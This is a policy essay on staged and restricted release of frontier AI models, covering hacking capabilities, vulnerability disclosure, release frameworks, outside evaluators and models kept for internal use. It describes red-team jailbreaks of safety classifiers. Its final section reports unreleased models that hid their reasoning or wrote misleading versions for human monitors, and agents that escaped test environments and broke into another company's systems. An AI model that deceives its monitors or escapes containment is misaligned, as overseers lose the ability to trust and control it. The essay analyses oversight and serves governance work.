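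The premise that attackers couldn't get similar help elsewhere held up best for GPT-3, since nobody published a model of similar size for almost two years. For Mythos Preview, it was doubtful within weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on general sale since April, completed the UK institute's simulated company attack as often as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint had. GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker at writing exploits, averaging 4.4 of 16 steps on ExploitBench against 9.9 for Mythos Preview, and its safeguards would have hindered a criminal, but attackers could still get part of the same help from it.

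Anthropic agreed in May that many companies would soon have models this capable, and gave this as a reason for the restriction. If criminals are going to get such a model within months, defenders should have one first. This is a good argument for a short delay if defenders use the time well.

### What the first users fixed

GPT-2's early release gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text. OpenAI's simplest detector was right 88% of the time on the smallest version and 74% on the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector built on another language model reached about 95% on the largest version.

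A detector that is right 95% of the time is still too inaccurate to police a website. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of posts are machine-written and the detector is equally accurate on human and machine-written posts. Of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. A spammer could also reduce the detector's accuracy by retraining the model. When OpenAI retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and kept using the original model as the detector, accuracy fell to 76%. Solaiman and colleagues expected platforms to need other clues too, such as how fast an account posts.

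In the first month or so of Project Glasswing, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

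These are the partners' and Anthropic's own figures, but a fix is something outsiders can often confirm. The main weakness is that finding flaws doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes them, and Anthropic's update gives no total for fixes by partners. It does for open-source software, where the picture was poor:

| Open-source flaws rated high or critical, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
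| Likely to be real and that severe, judging by those checked | Nearly 3,900 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the flaws reported to them and about 2% of those likely to exist. Several asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes, which took two weeks on average. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed across all severities had been fixed.

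Anthropic replies that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, and that Anthropic had probably missed some fixes made without an announcement. Both points are reasonable. The flaws existed before Mythos Preview found them, so the project didn't create that danger, although a leaked list of unfixed flaws would be very useful to criminals. The evidence supports the third premise well for large companies that maintain their own code, but only weakly for volunteers. More months of restricted access would do little for volunteers unless someone also paid people to write the fixes.

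### Keeping everyone else out

In 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing its weights. One was that the company could end uses that turned out to be harmful. It reviewed each customer's application before launch and promised to cut off harassment, spam and attempts to radicalise people. The other two reasons were that selling access would pay for research, and that the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used the weights anyway.

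A developer can lose that control if someone steals the weights, as the early leak of Stable Diffusion showed, or misuses an authorised account. Anthropic itself doesn't fully vouch for the fourth premise against the most capable attackers. It wrote in June 2026 that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, though it did not think such states were prioritising this.

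Adding organisations to a preview also makes a breach more likely. If each one had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of letting an outsider into its account, the chance of at least one breach would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. But a stolen account is much less serious than stolen weights because the developer can close the account. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. Restricted access probably keeps out most ordinary criminals for a few months, which addresses a large share of the risk from a hacking tool.

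### What a delay costs

A delay postpones the good uses of a model along with the bad ones. The loss was small for GPT-2 because people could build writing aids and code completion tools on the smaller versions. Holding back Mythos Preview postponed its use in security work by the many organisations outside Glasswing and in research in biology and other sciences.

In an example with invented figures, general use of a model is worth $1 billion a month to the public, and a wave of cyberattacks would cost $100 billion. Delaying general release by two months costs $2 billion, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the attacks by more than two percentage points. Nobody has published an estimate of that reduction for any real model. Each extra month of delay probably lowers the risk by less than the month before, because defenders fix the easiest flaws first and rivals catch up,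 while the monthly cost stays about the same.

Willison, an independent software developer who had no access to Mythos Preview, called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". Anthropic also lost sales by restricting the model, which counts in its favour. But when outsiders lose two months in which they might have found a flaw, the public bears most of the loss.

Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 sooner with overly broad safeguards. This reduced the harm from delay for lawyers and programmers, who could use the model on most subjects, but the safeguards restricted biologists and chemists more than necessary.

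### Conditions for opening access

OpenAI never set a measurable condition for releasing the rest of GPT-2. In May 2019 it listed factors it had considered, such as how easily each model size produced coherent text and how soon others might replicate it, and said it remained uncertain about some of them. It still published every version within nine months.

OpenAI credited progress with safeguards for ending GPT-3's waitlist. This progress included models that followed instructions better, a free content filter, reviews of applications before launch, and monitoring for misuse. These were real changes, but OpenAI hadn't said in 2020 how good the safeguards needed to be for the waitlist to end. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether GPT-3 had met a condition or the company had become ready to sell it more widely.

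Anthropic came closer to stating a condition for release. In April 2026 it said it first needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and that it would try new ones on a less risky Opus model. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards. Eighteen days later it launched Fable 5, saying its safeguards were now robust enough.

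At launch, Anthropic cited a bug bounty in which over 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. According to the system card, the bounty had mostly targeted Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and succeeded on two individual tasks. They couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might. A separate, private contest targeted Fable 5 and drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 670.

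Other testers got further. Within a few hours, the UK institute got Fable 5 to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. Trajectory Labs, a company hired to test the safeguards, spent five days adapting an earlier method, then used the protected Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

Anthropic said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. On these results, they roughly met that expectation for long, complex attacks but not for single questions. They were still a large improvement. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of simple hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards.

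After the launch, a researcher said they had bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information. The evidence supports the claim that Fable 5's safeguards were hard to break, but it was too thin to show that they would "reliably prevent misuse", as Anthropic described its own condition at launch. If Anthropic had fixed a numerical threshold in advance, such as 20 days of expert attack without a universal jailbreak, outsiders could have judged whether the safeguards met it.

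### What the companies' frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written framework that bases a model's required safeguards on its capabilities. A model that crosses a capability threshold generally needs stronger safeguards, and the company can release it once it judges those safeguards sufficient.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Compliance Framework use the same two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the upper one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold. It judged that the model fell short of the upper one, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for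 earlier models. In an exercise on protecting crops from disease, teams of biologists worked with the model for 16 hours. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams with one.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cybersecurity tiers, which covers models that help with known kinds of attack but still depend on people for large operations. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore seems to have withheld Mythos Preview, its best-known such decision, on the company's judgement rather than because the model had reached the upper tier.

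The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model that reaches its "high" level, and also during development for one that reaches "critical", the highest level. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability, and that it introduced new safety practices. On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra had reached the critical threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that only trusted testers would get the strongest hacking abilities at first. OpenAI launched Astra two days after the announcement, so even a model at the highest threshold was released in stages after a delay of weeks.

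The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

None of the three developers requires an outsider's agreement before release. Anthropic engages outside evaluators under its compliance framework and uses their results in its decisions, but its own Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. OpenAI's 2025 text provides for outside tests when the company thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. Google DeepMind also decides when to involve outsiders. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, makes outside testing the default.

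Developers also decide how to respond when their estimate of a risk goes up. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, and released the model. Releasing it may well have been right, but the framework left the decision to the company.

### Other explanations

A developer could restrict a model for reasons that have little to do with danger, and several such reasons fit part of the record.

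Computing capacity was scarce. OpenAI called its GPT-3 models very expensive to run, and Anthropic charged Glasswing partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. The shortage would explain a small preview or a limit on subscriptions, but not why Fable 5 passes biology questions to another model while answering equally long questions about law.

Accusations of publicity-seeking go back to GPT-2. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of press coverage about research that was "too dangerous to release". KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discussed the accusation that the company wanted hype, though the writer was also "pretty shocked" by how good the model was. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may read a warning that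 a model is dangerous as a sign that it is powerful. Publicity alone can't account for 271 fixed vulnerabilities in Firefox, but a company can benefit from the attention even when the danger is real.

Developers partly admit that they restrict models to prevent copying. Fable 5 has a classifier against distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". Critics quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reply that distillation is a standard part of AI development. In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic justified limits on using the model to build frontier models by the danger of speeding up less careful developers, but another section calls these limits "competitive use safeguards". Concern about copying explains the restriction of Mythos Preview less well, since Anthropic offered a model of similar ability to everyone two months later.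 OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in warning about open weights, because closed-model developers stand to gain from scrutiny of their open competitors, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out.

Large customers have benefited from staged access. In September 2020, when its API had received tens of thousands of applications, OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. Glasswing's launch partners were mostly very large companies. That choice of partners is consistent with favouritism, but also with the stated aim of protecting the software most people depend on, because large companies produce much of that software.

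Different internal records would help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Access widens when safeguards pass tests | Risk assessments written before the decision |
| Scarce capacity | Limits cover all subjects and ease when new chips arrive | Weekly figures for capacity and demand |
| Publicity | Dramatic claims that outsiders can't check | Launch plans, and the share of claims later confirmed |
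| Copying | Limits fall hardest on rivals and heavy users | Refused accounts, with reasons |
| Large customers | Big spenders get in without critical software, while small maintainers wait | All applications, with spending and decisions |

A company can have several reasons for holding a model back, so the useful test is whether it would have made the same decision if the danger had been its only reason. On the public evidence, that seems likely for Mythos Preview and uncertain for GPT-3, since OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons for choosing an API. Developers publish few of the records that would settle the question, but they could show them to an auditor in confidence.

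### The outsiders' argument

Outside evaluators have an argument of their own, which is shorter:

1. A developer's claims about a release need independent checking.
2. Checking them needs access to the model.
3. Therefore, outsiders should have access before the release.

The bug bounty is good evidence for the first premise. Anyone who read only the launch announcement would have thought that people had spent 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5, and the UK institute learned more about the safeguards in a few days. The second premise is true of most claims about abilities and safeguards, but a careful reader of the system card could catch the problem with the bounty without using the model.

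The conclusion that outsiders should check the claims before release doesn't quite follow, because they could check them afterwards. It holds only if a later check would come too late to prevent much of the harm. This is plainly true of open weights but less clear for a model behind an API. Even there, an early check has more influence. Ticong reports that Anthropic changed its defences in response to government testers' findings in 2025, and that testers who are shut out before launch miss the period when such changes are easiest. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommended a middle course, with audits during a staged release, so that the people a model affects would benefit from the improvements.

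Developers can fairly object that checking every claim would delay every launch. The case for outside testing before launch is strongest for the few claims on which the release decision depends. If a company says a model is safe to sell because its classifiers work, outsiders should be able to test the classifiers first, but they don't need early access to verify the model's score on a law exam.

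Deciding on outside access is harder when a model is too dangerous to share widely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model has a serious flaw its developer has missed. Each outside team has a 50% chance of finding the flaw and a 1% chance of leaking the model, and a leak would be ten times as bad as missing the flaw. The first team adds 50 percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw, the second 25, the third 12.5 and the fourth 6.25. Because a leak is ten times as bad, each team's 1% risk cancels out about 10 points of benefit, so the developer should admit three teams. If the teams worked at the developer's offices and the risk of a leak fell to 0.1% per team, the developer should admit six.

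The argument therefore holds only in part. It supports early access for a few capable teams under strict security, but not for everyone who would like to study the model. The UK institute tested Mythos Preview while the public had no access, so a developer can restrict a model and still have outsiders check it. The institute's hacking exercise in July, in which models attacked real people, shows that these teams must also be able to contain the models they test.

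A developer's claim that a model is too dangerous to share needs checking. If a developer could avoid outside tests by making this claim, the models that most needed independent scrutiny would get less of it than other models.

### Models kept for internal use

Some models now have no planned release. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described one, called Model 2, that its staff used "heavily" for coding, work by agents and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suggests several possible good reasons for keeping it back, including that it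 may be specialised for internal tasks or too dangerous to release.

By November the issue extended well beyond one experimental model. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for human monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

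The report relies on more than two dozen people but names none of them, so readers can't check what any of them saw. Public events support parts of it. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so stronger internal models do exist. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists cases in which models escaped their test environments at several companies, including OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The claims about hidden reasoning in the newest models are harder to assess because no outsider has published a test of them.

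Neither company denied the report's main points. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

That reply shows a limit of the six-premise argument, which is about bad actors getting hold of a model. If the danger is that the model itself deceives its overseers or breaks out of a test, withholding it from the public removes only some of its opportunities to do so. While the model is held back, the developer's staff are the people most exposed to it, and they may be giving it access to the company's code and training systems.

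The outsiders' argument also needs to change, because a right to test a model before release is useless if the model is never released. The same reasoning applies equally well to a company's claim that a model is safe to use internally. Evaluators would then need access before the developer starts using the model heavily in its own work, such as writing the code that trains its successor. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic could allow this if it covers the strongest models and begins early enough.
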